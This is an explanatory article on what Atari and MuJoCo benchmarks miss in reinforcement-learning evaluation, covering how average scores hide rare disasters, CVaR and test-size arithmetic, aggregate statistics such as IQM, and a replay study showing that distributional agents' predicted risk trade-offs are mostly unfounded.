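# What Atari and MuJoCo fail to test in reinforcement-learning agents: rare bad outcomes, partial observability and generalisation

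## What do Atari and MuJoCo test, and how are agents scored on them?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers mostly compare its methods on two families of simulated tasks: video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, and simulated bodies that learn to run and hop in the physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). A new method usually has to achieve a higher average score than competing methods on one of these families. The value of such a score depends on what the tasks contain and on a long list of settings, many of which are software defaults that researchers did not choose.

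### Agents, environments and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by interacting with an environment. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward (a single number) and some information about the new situation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns this information into actions. Most benchmark tasks are divided into episodes, which run from a starting position to an ending, such as game over or a time limit, after which the environment resets.

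The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, and the observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. In poker, a player can't see the other players' cards, but they are still part of the state.

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the agent observes the whole state. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, writes it as a list of five things:

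$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{A}, \rho_0, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{P} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $\rho_0$ the probability of each starting state, $\mathcal{R}(x,a)$ the reward for taking action $a$ in state $x$, and $\mathcal{P}(x,a)(x')$ the probability that state $x'$ comes next. In plain words, the current state and the chosen action fix the odds of what follows, and the earlier history adds nothing. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value:

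$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(x_0, a_0) + \gamma\,\mathcal{R}(x_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\,\mathcal{R}(x_2, a_2) + \dots\big]$$

The sum adds up the rewards, shrinking later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, and the $\mathbb{E}$ averages this total over all possible random outcomes. Two policies with the same average are equally good by this measure, however much their individual runs differ.

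The partially observable version, or POMDP, adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and a rule $O$ for producing them:

$$\langle \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{A}, \rho_0, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{P}, \Omega, O \rangle$$

$O(x,a)(\omega)$ is the probability of observing $\omega$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$. The environment works as it does in an MDP, but the agent sees only $\omega$, which gives partial information about the state. The best policy in an MDP needs only the current state, but in a POMDP a policy that uses only the latest observation is generally not the best one. The agent therefore needs memory, either a record of recent observations or a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is.

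Benchmark tables report the return, which is the undiscounted sum of the rewards that an agent collects in one episode, $G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$. As Castro points out, most agents maximise a discounted sum in training instead. This mismatch is mostly deliberate, because agents tend to play better when they train on the discounted sum.

The same trained agent's returns vary from run to run because of chance in the environment, in the starting position or in the agent's own choices. The return distribution records how often each return occurs. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the returns falls, so the 50 percent quantile is the median. The rare very bad returns make up the lower tail and the rare very good ones the upper tail. For example, if a simulated runner collects 3,000 points in 97 runs out of 100 but trips early and collects only 200 in each of the other three,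 its average return is 2,916 and its median is 3,000. Neither number reflects the three falls much, but the 2 percent quantile does, because it is 200. CVaR (conditional value at risk) also reflects them, because it is the average return over a given share of episodes, starting from the worst.

Much of the writing on risk measures losses instead of gains. If loss is the return with its sign reversed, the same worst episodes are at the high quantiles of loss and the low quantiles of return.

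Real agents' returns can also have a thick lower tail. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) compared two policies for a simulated hopping robot that earned similar returns. They repeatedly applied one small training update to each original policy, using different random data each time, and measured the return after each update. One policy's returns clustered around the mean. The other's had a thick lower tail, and that policy hopped with a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more prone to failure. These returns come from slightly altered copies of an agent rather than repeated runs of one agent, but they illustrate the shape of distribution that matters here.

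### How researchers run Atari

Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced the Atari test platform in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) to test agents that are not specialised to any one task. It connects a learning program to Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600 console, which gives access to hundreds of games. Papers normally use around 60 of them. The agent receives the screen image and chooses among up to 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. Its rewards are the points it scores.

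Hardly anyone uses the games in this raw form. Most of the usual settings come from the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network agent that Mnih and colleagues used in 2015 to reach human-level play on a large share of the games.

With frame skip, the emulator repeats each chosen action for four frames, which makes learning easier and simulation faster. The software then merges the last two of those frames, because the console drew some objects only on every other frame, and typically shrinks the result to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels. With frame stacking, the agent receives the four most recent images together. A single still from *Pong* does not reveal which way the ball is moving, and four in a row do. (Atari is thus, taken literally, a partially observable problem that stacking partly repairs.)

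Agents usually train for 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions at four frames each, which is about 38 days of continuous play. The shorter Atari 100k benchmark tests how much an agent can learn from little experience. It allows 100,000 decisions, which is 400,000 frames or just under two hours of play.

Point values vary enormously between games, and a learning program that works well with rewards of 1 may work badly with rewards of 1,000. Mnih and colleagues therefore clipped every reward in training to between -1 and 1, so that the same settings would work for every game. Castro notes that the agent then receives the same reward whether it earns 1 point or 1,000. Researchers still use the real game score for final results, so here too they rank agents on a different quantity from the one used in training.

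Many games give the player several lives. Researchers can end each training episode when the agent loses a life, which may teach it that dying matters, or let the episode run until the game is over. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommended using only the game-over signal, partly because the number of lives is game-specific information and partly because earlier work had found that ending episodes at the loss of a life could hurt performance. Researchers never settled on one practice. Castro lists two popular libraries that end episodes this way by default and two that don't, and shows that the choice can change results a good deal.

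The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so every game starts in the same state and the same button presses always produce the same outcome. An agent can exploit this by memorising a sequence of presses. The older remedy is to begin each episode with a random number of "do nothing" actions, usually up to 30. This varies the starting position, but the game is just as predictable afterwards. In some games, such as *Freeway*, the idle start has no effect.

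Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions instead. At every frame the emulator ignores the agent's choice with some probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the action it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

The usual value is 0.25. According to *Environment Specifications*, from the Farama Foundation (which maintains both this platform and the standard MuJoCo tasks), that was the highest setting at which human play-testers could not detect any lag. The disturbance is mild because a new action has only a one in four chance of starting at least one frame late, and when each decision lasts four frames, the chance that it never takes effect is $0.25^4$, or about 0.4 percent. The agent can also change its action in the meantime. In *Q\*bert*, where one wrong hop sends the player off a pyramid,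 an agent can switch to "do nothing" before it lands near the edge and will very probably be safe, whereas a fixed delay would carry it over the edge.

Sticky actions have been the recommended setting for years, but they are not used consistently. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the current list of games, includes two registered versions of each game, one with 25 percent stickiness and one with none. The maintainers describe the version with none as the most popular. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used training library, also leaves stickiness off by default in its *Atari Wrappers*. Two papers that report Atari results may therefore have run noticeably different tasks, and a score means little unless the reader knows which settings were used.

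To compare games whose scores have nothing in common, researchers convert each one to a human-normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

A score of 0 means the agent plays no better than random button presses, and 1 means it matches a games tester employed by Mnih and colleagues. A "superhuman" score on Atari therefore means only that the agent beat that tester. Researchers average the return over many episodes, then combine the results over several seeds (independent training runs with different random choices), and often over all the games as well, so the final score doesn't show how any single episode went. The ranking of agents can also depend on the choice of games, which dramatically changed the outcome when Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later agent that builds on it.

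Machado and colleagues observed that in some Atari games an agent can get the most points by repeatedly collecting the same small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the aim of the game. They still used the score as their measure because everyone else did.

### How researchers run MuJoCo

MuJoCo simulates jointed bodies and their contact with the ground. In 2016 the software package Gym provided ready-made learning tasks built around a set of these bodies, and the Farama Foundation now maintains the tasks in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. The foundation's overview, *MuJoCo*, lists eleven tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid stand up. In six of them, the goal is to move a body forward. One of these bodies is a swimmer, and the other five, shown in the table, move over the ground on legs.

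| Task | Body | Torques the agent sets | Numbers it observes | Can an episode end early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, flat world | 3 | 11 | yes, at a fall |
| Walker2d | two legs, flat world | 6 | 17 | yes, at a fall |
| HalfCheetah | front and back leg, flat world | 6 | 17 | no |
| Ant | four legs, three dimensions | 8 | 105 | yes, if the torso leaves a set height range |
| Humanoid | arms and legs, three dimensions | 17 | 348 | yes, at a fall |

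In MuJoCo tasks, an action is a list of torques, one for each motorised joint, and each can take any value within a range. The agent receives the positions and velocities of its body parts as numbers rather than pixels, which gives it almost the full state. In the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the eleven numbers cover the height and tilt of the torso, the three joint angles, and the velocities of the torso and joints. They leave out only how far the body has travelled, which doesn't affect how it should move on endless flat ground. The three-dimensional tasks have longer lists, with 105 numbers in the Farama Foundation's *Ant* and 348 in the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, where the agent also receives the mass, inertia and contact forces of each body part.

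MuJoCo's physics is deterministic. Rahn and colleagues model the next state as a function of the last state and the action, so chance enters only through the starting state, which lies close to a fixed reference pose. In Hopper, each starting position and velocity varies by at most 0.005. After the start, the agent meets no random disturbances such as gusts of wind or patches of ice.

Rewards arrive at every step. For Hopper the formula is

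$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

where the 1 is a bonus for staying upright, $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, and the last term is a small charge for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time. A hopper that merely stood still throughout would collect about 1,000 points, and the reference score of 3,800 corresponds to an average speed of roughly 2.8 metres per second. The Humanoid earns 5 points a step for staying up, so standing alone is worth up to 5,000.

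A Hopper episode ends early if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The agent gets no separate penalty for falling, but it loses the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* has no upright bonus and no early ending. A cheetah that lands badly stays down and earns almost nothing until step 1,000, unless it gets moving again, as some did in experiments by Rahn and colleagues.

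Scoring on MuJoCo is simpler than on Atari because tasks such as Hopper have no human score to compare against. Papers report the average return, usually over several seeds. Scores also depend on the task version. In version 4 of Humanoid, for example, a bug set the penalty for hard contact with the ground to zero, and version 5 restored it.

### Why these two, and how much room is left

Machado and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing Atari: the games are varied, people find them challenging, and an independent party designed them, so researchers cannot tailor the test to suit a favourite method. Most benchmarks that researchers have built since lack this independence. MuJoCo's appeal was more practical, because it offered hard problems in continuous movement that ran quickly on ordinary computers. The engine has been free for everyone since 2022.

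Atari and MuJoCo both give researchers a fixed set of tasks on which to compare algorithms. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey that drew on more than 2,000 papers, compare such environments to the control variables of an experiment, because if everybody uses the same tasks, a difference in score can be attributed to the algorithm. Given the switches described above, this is true only of papers that used matching settings. Luo and colleagues also complain that researchers often choose environments for their popularity and not for their fit to the question. Popular environments then stay popular, because a new method has to be compared with earlier ones, whose scores are on Atari and MuJoCo.

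Scores on both benchmarks now have little room to rise. Agents can exceed the human score on Atari even within the two hours of play that the 100k version allows. Castro reports a general sense that Atari is saturated, meaning that further gains have become hard, though he thinks it remains useful for studying why agents behave as they do. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the MuJoCo tasks, acknowledges in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* that TD3 and SAC, two standard algorithms from 2018, can solve even the most complex of the tasks, and that the robot models date from around 2012 and are not realistic.

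*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) points out that for most popular benchmarks nobody knows the best possible policy, so a score can only be compared with other scores. An agent whose results have stopped improving may be near the optimum or well below it, so a plateau doesn't show that a benchmark is solved. Saturation on Atari and MuJoCo is best read as a decline in the benchmarks' ability to separate one good method from another. Much of the newer work on environments has moved to tasks for language-model agents, such as operating websites and repairing software. But Pleiss and colleagues still described Atari and MuJoCo in 2026 as the proving grounds for new algorithms, and their own experiments used PPO, TD3 and SAC, which became well known through their results on these benchmarks.

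Critics of these benchmarks object that a high average score reveals little about how bad an agent's rare worst episodes are. They also object that the tasks give the agent nearly all the information it needs, so the scores don't show how it would act if something important were hidden. And they doubt that a high-scoring agent would still perform well if the task changed even modestly.

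## How can a good average hide rare disasters?

An agent can have a high average return even if a few of its episodes go terribly wrong, because many small gains can outweigh a few very large losses. Researchers also estimate the average from a limited number of test episodes, and if the terrible episodes are rare enough, the test probably won't include any. Testing more episodes would improve the estimate, but gains would still offset losses in the average.

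### Two policies with different worst cases

Suppose that a company has to choose between two policies for the same task. Policy A returns 100 in every episode. Policy B returns 110 in almost every episode, but at random, once in 1,000 episodes, it returns -5,000. B's average return is

$$0.999 \times 110 + 0.001 \times (-5{,}000) = 104.9$$

so B has the better average. The disaster does count in this figure, since it pulls B's average down by about 5 points. But B earns 10 points more than A in all the other episodes, which more than makes up for it. Disasters would have to become almost twice as common, at one in 511 episodes, before the two averages were equal.

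Whether B is the better choice depends on what the numbers stand for. If they are small sums of money and the company runs the task thousands of times a day, B is sensible. If the -5,000 is a rough stand-in for a crash that injures someone, most people would want to know about that risk before choosing, and they can't see it from the average.

CVaR, the average return over the worst given share of episodes, does. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, define it for a return $X$ and a worst share $\tau$ as

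$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \sup_{b}\Big(b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b - X)^+\big]\Big)$$

Here $(b-X)^+$ is the shortfall, the amount by which a return $X$ falls below a threshold $b$, or zero if it doesn't. The "sup" means we use the threshold that makes the expression largest, which is the $\tau$ quantile of the returns. For policy B and the worst 1 percent, that threshold is 110. The average shortfall below 110 is $0.001 \times 5{,}110 = 5.11$, so the CVaR is $110 - 5.11/0.01 = -401$. The worst 1 percent of 1,000 episodes is ten episodes, one at -5,000 and nine at 110, and their average is also -401. Policy A's CVaR is 100.

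Many papers use a shorter definition, the average of all returns at or below the $\tau$ quantile. Wang and colleagues point out that the two definitions agree if returns vary continuously. They differ for policy B, whose 1 percent quantile is 110. Every episode returns 110 or less, so the shorter formula averages all of them and gives 104.9. A researcher could report a "1 percent CVaR" computed this way and still rank B first.

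The choice of $\tau$ also matters. B's CVaR is -5,000 over the worst 0.1 percent of episodes and about 8 over the worst 5 percent. It exceeds A's only when it is calculated over more than the worst half of episodes.

The average is sometimes a good guide to the tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that if failures are rarer than the chosen share $\tau$, and all other episodes earn the maximum return, then CVaR rises and falls exactly with the average. If every candidate policy normally earned 110, ranking them by average would also rank them by safety. The average misleads when the riskier policy earns more in ordinary episodes, as B does. This is common outside simulations, because cutting a safety margin usually saves time or money.

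In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) found the same gap in trained agents. They trained 175 policies on simulated navigation tasks and on MuJoCo's Hopper and Ant, adding an artificial cost with occasional large spikes and setting a limit on cost for each task. Eighteen of the final policies kept within the limit on average but exceeded it in the worst 5 percent of their episodes. Most combinations of method and task didn't show this pattern. Because the researchers designed the spikes themselves, the result is weak evidence of how often the gap would occur in the standard tasks.

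### How many episodes would a test need?

If a disaster has probability $p$ in each episode, the chance that a test of $n$ episodes contains none is $(1-p)^n$. For policy B and 100 episodes, this is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 percent. In a test without a disaster, the researcher sees a return of 110 in every episode, and the usual error bar has zero width because the results don't vary. In the other tests, at least one disaster occurs and the average is 59 or lower. The true average is 104.9, so the test usually overestimates B and occasionally underestimates it by a wide margin.

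If disasters occur in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, it takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. We can also use this arithmetic to estimate the failure rate $p$ of an agent that has never failed in testing. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, so if nothing went wrong in $n$ episodes, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no complications, and advised using it for more than 30 cases.

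Thirty episodes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10 percent. If policy B failed that often, its average return would be about -400, so thirty episodes are too few to establish even that B has a higher average return than A.

It also takes many more episodes to measure how common disasters are than to see one. A 3,000-episode test of B will usually contain between one and six disasters, and the estimated 1 percent CVaR then ranges from -60 to -912. The relative error in the estimated disaster rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of disasters observed, so estimating the rate to within about 10 percent requires around 100 disasters, or around 100,000 episodes.

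Published tests are mostly far smaller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) tested each agent on altered Atari games for 30 episodes per game. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for running electricity grids, prescribes between 10 and 50 episodes for each seed. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) ran each MuJoCo policy 30 times, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) used 100 episodes of each Atari game after each training run. Tests can be much larger in research that deals directly with extreme losses. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), a study of hedging, tested each policy on 100,000 simulated paths and on another 3,000 that represent extreme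 scenarios.

| Source | Test episodes per trained policy | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 disaster | Failure rate that a clean test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PowerZooJax* | 10 to 50 | 99% to 95% | 26% to 6% |
| Hou and colleagues | 20 | 98% | 14% |
| Delfosse and colleagues | 30 per game | 97% | 10% |
| Chan and colleagues, MuJoCo | 30 | 97% | 10% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 100 per game | 90% | 3% |
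| *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* | 100,000 | almost 0% | 0.003% |

Running only a few test episodes is often reasonable for a study's purpose. Delfosse and colleagues wanted to know whether average scores fall when a game changes, and the falls were large enough to show up in 30 episodes. But small tests limit how well a study can measure rare bad outcomes. With 20 episodes, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, the "worst 5 percent" is the single worst episode.

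Pooling episodes from several training seeds gives a larger sample, but each seed produces a different policy, and one may fail much more often than the rest. The pooled failure rate describes the training method rather than any single agent someone might deploy.

Cost is the obvious reason for short tests. On a MuJoCo task with 1,000 steps per episode, 3,000 test episodes take three million steps, while Chan and colleagues used only two million to train each policy. (There are cheaper ways to estimate rare failure rates, for instance by restarting a simulator from chosen states.)

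### What happens to the tail in a results table

Even when a disaster occurs during testing, readers of the paper may not find out about it. Suppose five training runs each produce a policy like B, the researcher tests each for 100 episodes, and one of the 500 episodes ends in disaster. The run containing that episode averages 58.9 and the other four average 110, so the average over seeds is 99.8. If the benchmark has 26 games, all scored on the same scale, the disaster lowers the average over games by about 0.4 points, which looks like a slightly weaker agent in the final table.

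Some summaries discard low results. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) bases its score for each Atari game on only the best quarter of the hyperparameter configurations tried (hyperparameters are settings the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate). This is a fair way to estimate what a well-tuned method can do, but it doesn't show how badly a poor configuration might perform.

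The most influential case is the interquartile mean (IQM), which Agarwal and colleagues proposed to solve a different problem. Training is so expensive that researchers usually do only three to ten runs per game, and the results vary a lot between runs. To find out how much this matters, Agarwal's team trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to imitate what a typical paper would have reported.

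The variation was large enough to undermine published comparisons. Papers had mostly reported the median over games, and many of those medians were far too high or too low. An algorithm called DER was probably better than one called OTR, although the published numbers ranked OTR higher. The study found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, argues that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds for each algorithm and environment.

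The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the normalised scores from all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five runs on each of 26 games, there are 130 scores, and about 32 are dropped from each end. One game can dominate the ordinary mean. On *James Bond*, for example, two of the agents that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored more than 50 times the human reference. The median ignores such extremes, but an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without affecting it. The IQM avoids the first problem and reduces the second. It also varies much less than the median from one set of runs to another, so it is more reliable when there are only a few runs.

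This is a sound method for checking whether we would get the same ranking if we trained everything again. It is the wrong statistic for anyone worried about failures, because a score already in the worst quarter can fall much further without changing the IQM. The discarded quarter will also mostly contain scores from games the agent plays badly, rather than unlucky episodes, because the list mixes all the games and each score is already an average over 100 episodes.

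Agarwal and colleagues didn't intend the IQM to stand alone. They also recommended performance profiles, which keep the low scores. A profile is a curve that gives, for each score $s$, the share of runs that did better:

$$\text{profile}(s) = \frac{\text{number of runs, on all games together, that score above } s}{\text{total number of runs}}$$

If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, that algorithm is better at every quantile. But when the comparison covers many games, the curves usually cross.

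They also recommended the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a human-level score of 1. This is the same kind of quantity as the $\mathbb{E}[(b-X)^+]$ in the formula for CVaR, so low scores count in full. It made progress on Atari look less impressive, because newer algorithms had higher scores overall but seemed to do worse on the games where agents were still below human level.

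*MINT* (2026), a November paper on Atari 100k, reports the IQM, the optimality gap and a profile, with five seeds per game. In the profile, the new method has fewer runs than an older one, DrQ, above the low score thresholds but more above the high ones. A single average would have hidden this difference. But a profile built from run averages still leaves out the scores of individual episodes. For policy B, it would show the run's average of 58.9 but no episode score of -5,000.

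### Measuring reliability directly

Chan and colleagues had already proposed measures of the variation that averages leave out. They separated variation within a training run, between training runs, and between repeated tests of one finished policy. For each, they measured the spread of the middle half of the results and used CVaR to measure risk. During training, for example, they applied CVaR to the drops from one evaluation to the next and to the decline from the best performance so far.

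CVaR across runs is the average final performance of the worst training runs, which matters to someone who can train only once. CVaR across repeated tests of a fixed policy matters to someone about to deploy that policy, and of these measures it comes closest to measuring policy B's problem.

They applied the measures to five algorithms on MuJoCo, with 30 training runs each, and to four algorithms from the DQN family on 60 Atari games, with five runs each. On MuJoCo, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance but ranked relatively poorly on all the measures of reliability after training. On Atari, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, an algorithm that learns the distribution of returns, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. So standard algorithms can rank differently by typical score than by reliability, even on the standard benchmarks.

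The study is weaker evidence about rare disasters. Five percent of 30 test runs is one or two runs, and with only five training runs per Atari game, the worst 20 percent is a single run. Chan and colleagues also used the shorter definition of CVaR, which fails on policy B. Their results are about fairly ordinary bad outcomes, those that occur once in ten or twenty attempts.

### When rare wins supply most of the average

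Short tests can also underrate an agent. Suppose policy C returns 70,000 in one episode per 1,000 and 40 in the rest. Its average return is about 110, of which 70 points come from the rare win. In about 90 percent of 100-episode tests, the rare win won't occur and C will average exactly 40, so the researcher will probably reject it in favour of A.

Distributions like this are common in practice. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) mentions the power law behind the "80/20" rule, in which a small minority of cases accounts for most of the total. Under that power law, 92 percent of observations are below the true mean, and a sample average needs a great deal of data before it reliably estimates that mean.

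The upper tail is especially valuable if someone can run an agent many times and keep only the best result. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Best-of-k, the expected maximum of $k$ independent attempts. Policy A's Best-of-k is 100 for any $k$, while policy C's is about 6,700 when $k$ is 100. In one of the paper's experiments, models had to make computer programs run faster. Two standard methods that maximise average reward ended up copying the original program, while a method that gives extra weight to rare high rewards found programs 7.7 times as fast in the best of 1,024 attempts. Keeping only the best result works here because slow programs can be thrown away without harm, but a robot can't undo a fall down the stairs.

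The three policies rank C, B, A by true average, but testing each for 100 episodes has about an 82 percent chance of ranking them B, A, C. Short tests favour policies that combine small regular gains with rare large losses. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) describe the same bias among people. A manager who shares in the profits but not the losses, and is judged only on past performance, has an incentive to hide the risk of rare large losses. The same bias can arise with a learning algorithm even without such an incentive, because researchers who keep whichever policy did best in a short test will tend to select for hidden risks unintentionally.

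## Do Atari and MuJoCo contain tail risk for an agent to manage?

Atari and MuJoCo could fail to test how an agent handles rare bad outcomes in two ways. The tasks might contain so few real risk trade-offs that a cautious agent and an average-maximising agent would make the same choices, in which case researchers would need new tasks. Or the agents' returns might have bad lower tails that papers don't report, and researchers could fix this by reporting the tails on the existing benchmarks. The evidence suggests that small Atari-like games lack risk trade-offs. In simulated walking and running, it suggests that averages hide large tails, though these come from the training process and not from chance in the environment.

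Rare bad outcomes don't always give an agent a trade-off to manage. If a game crashed at random in 1 percent of episodes whatever the player did, every policy would have a bad tail that no agent could avoid. And if one action gives better returns than another at every quantile, cautious and bold agents alike should choose it, however bad its worst returns are.

### Why a bad episode costs so little

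A fixed policy needs some source of chance to produce more than one return. In an Atari game without sticky actions, a policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the same score every time, so its worst episode is also its average one. The usual sticky setting adds only brief delays. In MuJoCo, chance enters through tiny differences in the starting pose. (Some agents also choose their actions partly at random, which spreads out the returns on either benchmark.)

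Reward clipping also removes the size of large losses from an Atari agent's training signal. If rewards are clipped to between -1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, every discounted return lies between -100 and 100.

Failure loses an agent little reward in most of these tasks as well. An agent that misses the ball in *Breakout* loses a life and the chance to score more points, but its score can't drop below zero. An agent that falls in Hopper loses only the rest of the episode's rewards. Suppose a hopper normally returns 3,800 and falls almost immediately in one episode out of 1,000. Its average drops by about 4 points, and its CVaR over the worst 1 percent of episodes is about 3,420, which is 10 percent below the average. By contrast, policy B in the earlier example lost about 46 ordinary episodes' worth of reward in a single disaster.

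These features make severe tails less likely but don't rule them out. A slight difference in starting pose could still tip over a robot with an unsteady gait, and a game could contain a few moments at which one move is much riskier than another. Researchers have to measure the returns that follow particular actions to find such moments, and they can use agents that predict their own return distributions to help decide where to look.

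### Agents that predict the whole return distribution

DQN and similar agents predict one number for each action, the average return that would follow it. Distributional reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict the whole return distribution instead. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation behind it as

$$Z(s,a) \stackrel{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma\, Z(s',a')$$

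Here $Z(s,a)$ is the random discounted return after action $a$ in state $s$, $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution, though their values can differ in any given episode. In training, the agent moves its prediction for the current state towards the reward it received plus its discounted prediction for the next state. Because the agent learns partly from its own predictions, which researchers call bootstrapping, an error about one state can spread to others.

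The main algorithms differ in how they represent the distribution. C51 fixes a set of possible returns and learns a probability for each. QR-DQN fixes the probabilities and learns the corresponding returns, which are the quantiles. IQN trains a network to output the return at any quantile.

Théate and Ernst point out that most distributional agents learn the whole distribution of returns but then pick the action with the highest average. A high Atari score is therefore not evidence that an agent's predicted tails are right. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, warned that distributional methods have no general guarantee of finding the best policy for a risk measure such as CVaR. Researchers have nevertheless used the predicted distributions to choose safer actions and to monitor agents for danger, for example in autonomous driving.

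### Do the predicted trade-offs exist?

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, checked such predictions by replaying the same moments of a game thousands of times. For each state, Prasad took the two actions with the highest predicted averages and calculated the excess Wasserstein gap between their return distributions:

$$\Delta = W_1(Z_1, Z_2) - |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

$W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average absolute difference between matching quantiles of the two return distributions, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their averages. If one action is better at every quantile, all the differences have the same sign, so $W_1$ equals $|\mu_1 - \mu_2|$ and the gap is zero. The gap is positive only if each action is better at some quantiles, which is what makes choosing between them a risk trade-off.

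We can work this out for policies A and B. B's return is 10 higher than A's at 99.9 percent of the quantiles and 5,100 lower at the other 0.1 percent, so

$$W_1 = 0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 5{,}100 = 15.09$$

The averages differ by 4.89, which leaves a gap of 10.2, twice the part of the difference that favours A (5.1). In general, the gap is twice the smaller part, so it is large only if both actions have substantial advantages.

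Prasad trained 33 agents on three games from MinAtar, a set of small, simplified versions of Atari games. Fifteen used QR-DQN, nine used C51 and nine used IQN. Sticky actions (at 10 percent) and objects that appear at random added some chance to the games. From each agent's play, Prasad collected 2,000 different states, ranked them by the size of the predicted gap, and chose 49 from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2 percent.

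To get the true distributions, Prasad's program reloaded a saved copy of the game, forced one of the two actions, and let the agent play on until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed. It did this 2,000 times for each action. Prasad counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if the predicted gap was too large to be plausible given the replays. A trade-off counted as confirmed only if the measured gap was clearly larger than the gap between two halves of the replays for a single action, which can only be noise. Many of the smaller predicted trade-offs were neither refuted nor confirmed.

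This kind of test is easy to get wrong, and two of Prasad's early versions gave convincing but false results. In one, copying the game also copied its random-number generator, so every replay had the same future and none of the predicted risk appeared real. The other used only 200 replays per action. With so few, noise alone produced an average gap of about 0.07 in one *Breakout* state where the returns varied a lot, and a small fixed cut-off counted two-thirds of the predictions as confirmed.

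The corrected test refuted between 40 and 95 percent of the strongest predicted trade-offs, depending on the game and the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Agents | Refuted in top 2%: *Breakout* | *Seaquest* | *Asterix* | Confirmed, all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 15 | 84% | 84% | 66% | 0 of 735 |
| C51 | 9 | 81% | 95% | 57% | 0 of 441 |
| IQN | 9 | 64% | 79% | 40% | 0 of 441 |

The predicted gaps barely correlated with the measured ones. The method itself produces some of the high refutation rate, because replays can contradict only fairly large predictions. Prasad therefore shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its 49 states and repeated the test. In the top 2 percent, the replays refuted 79 percent of the real predictions and an average of 81 percent of the shuffled ones. So the agents did no better than chance at locating risky choices.

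In 14 of the 70 *Breakout* states with the strongest QR-DQN predictions, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 replays gave the same return, yet the agents still predicted trade-offs, with gaps as high as 0.44. Agents that differed only in their seed also predicted trade-offs in different places, which suggests that the predictions came from the training process and not from the game. Prasad suspects the cause is bootstrapping from a policy that keeps changing, since all three algorithms do this.

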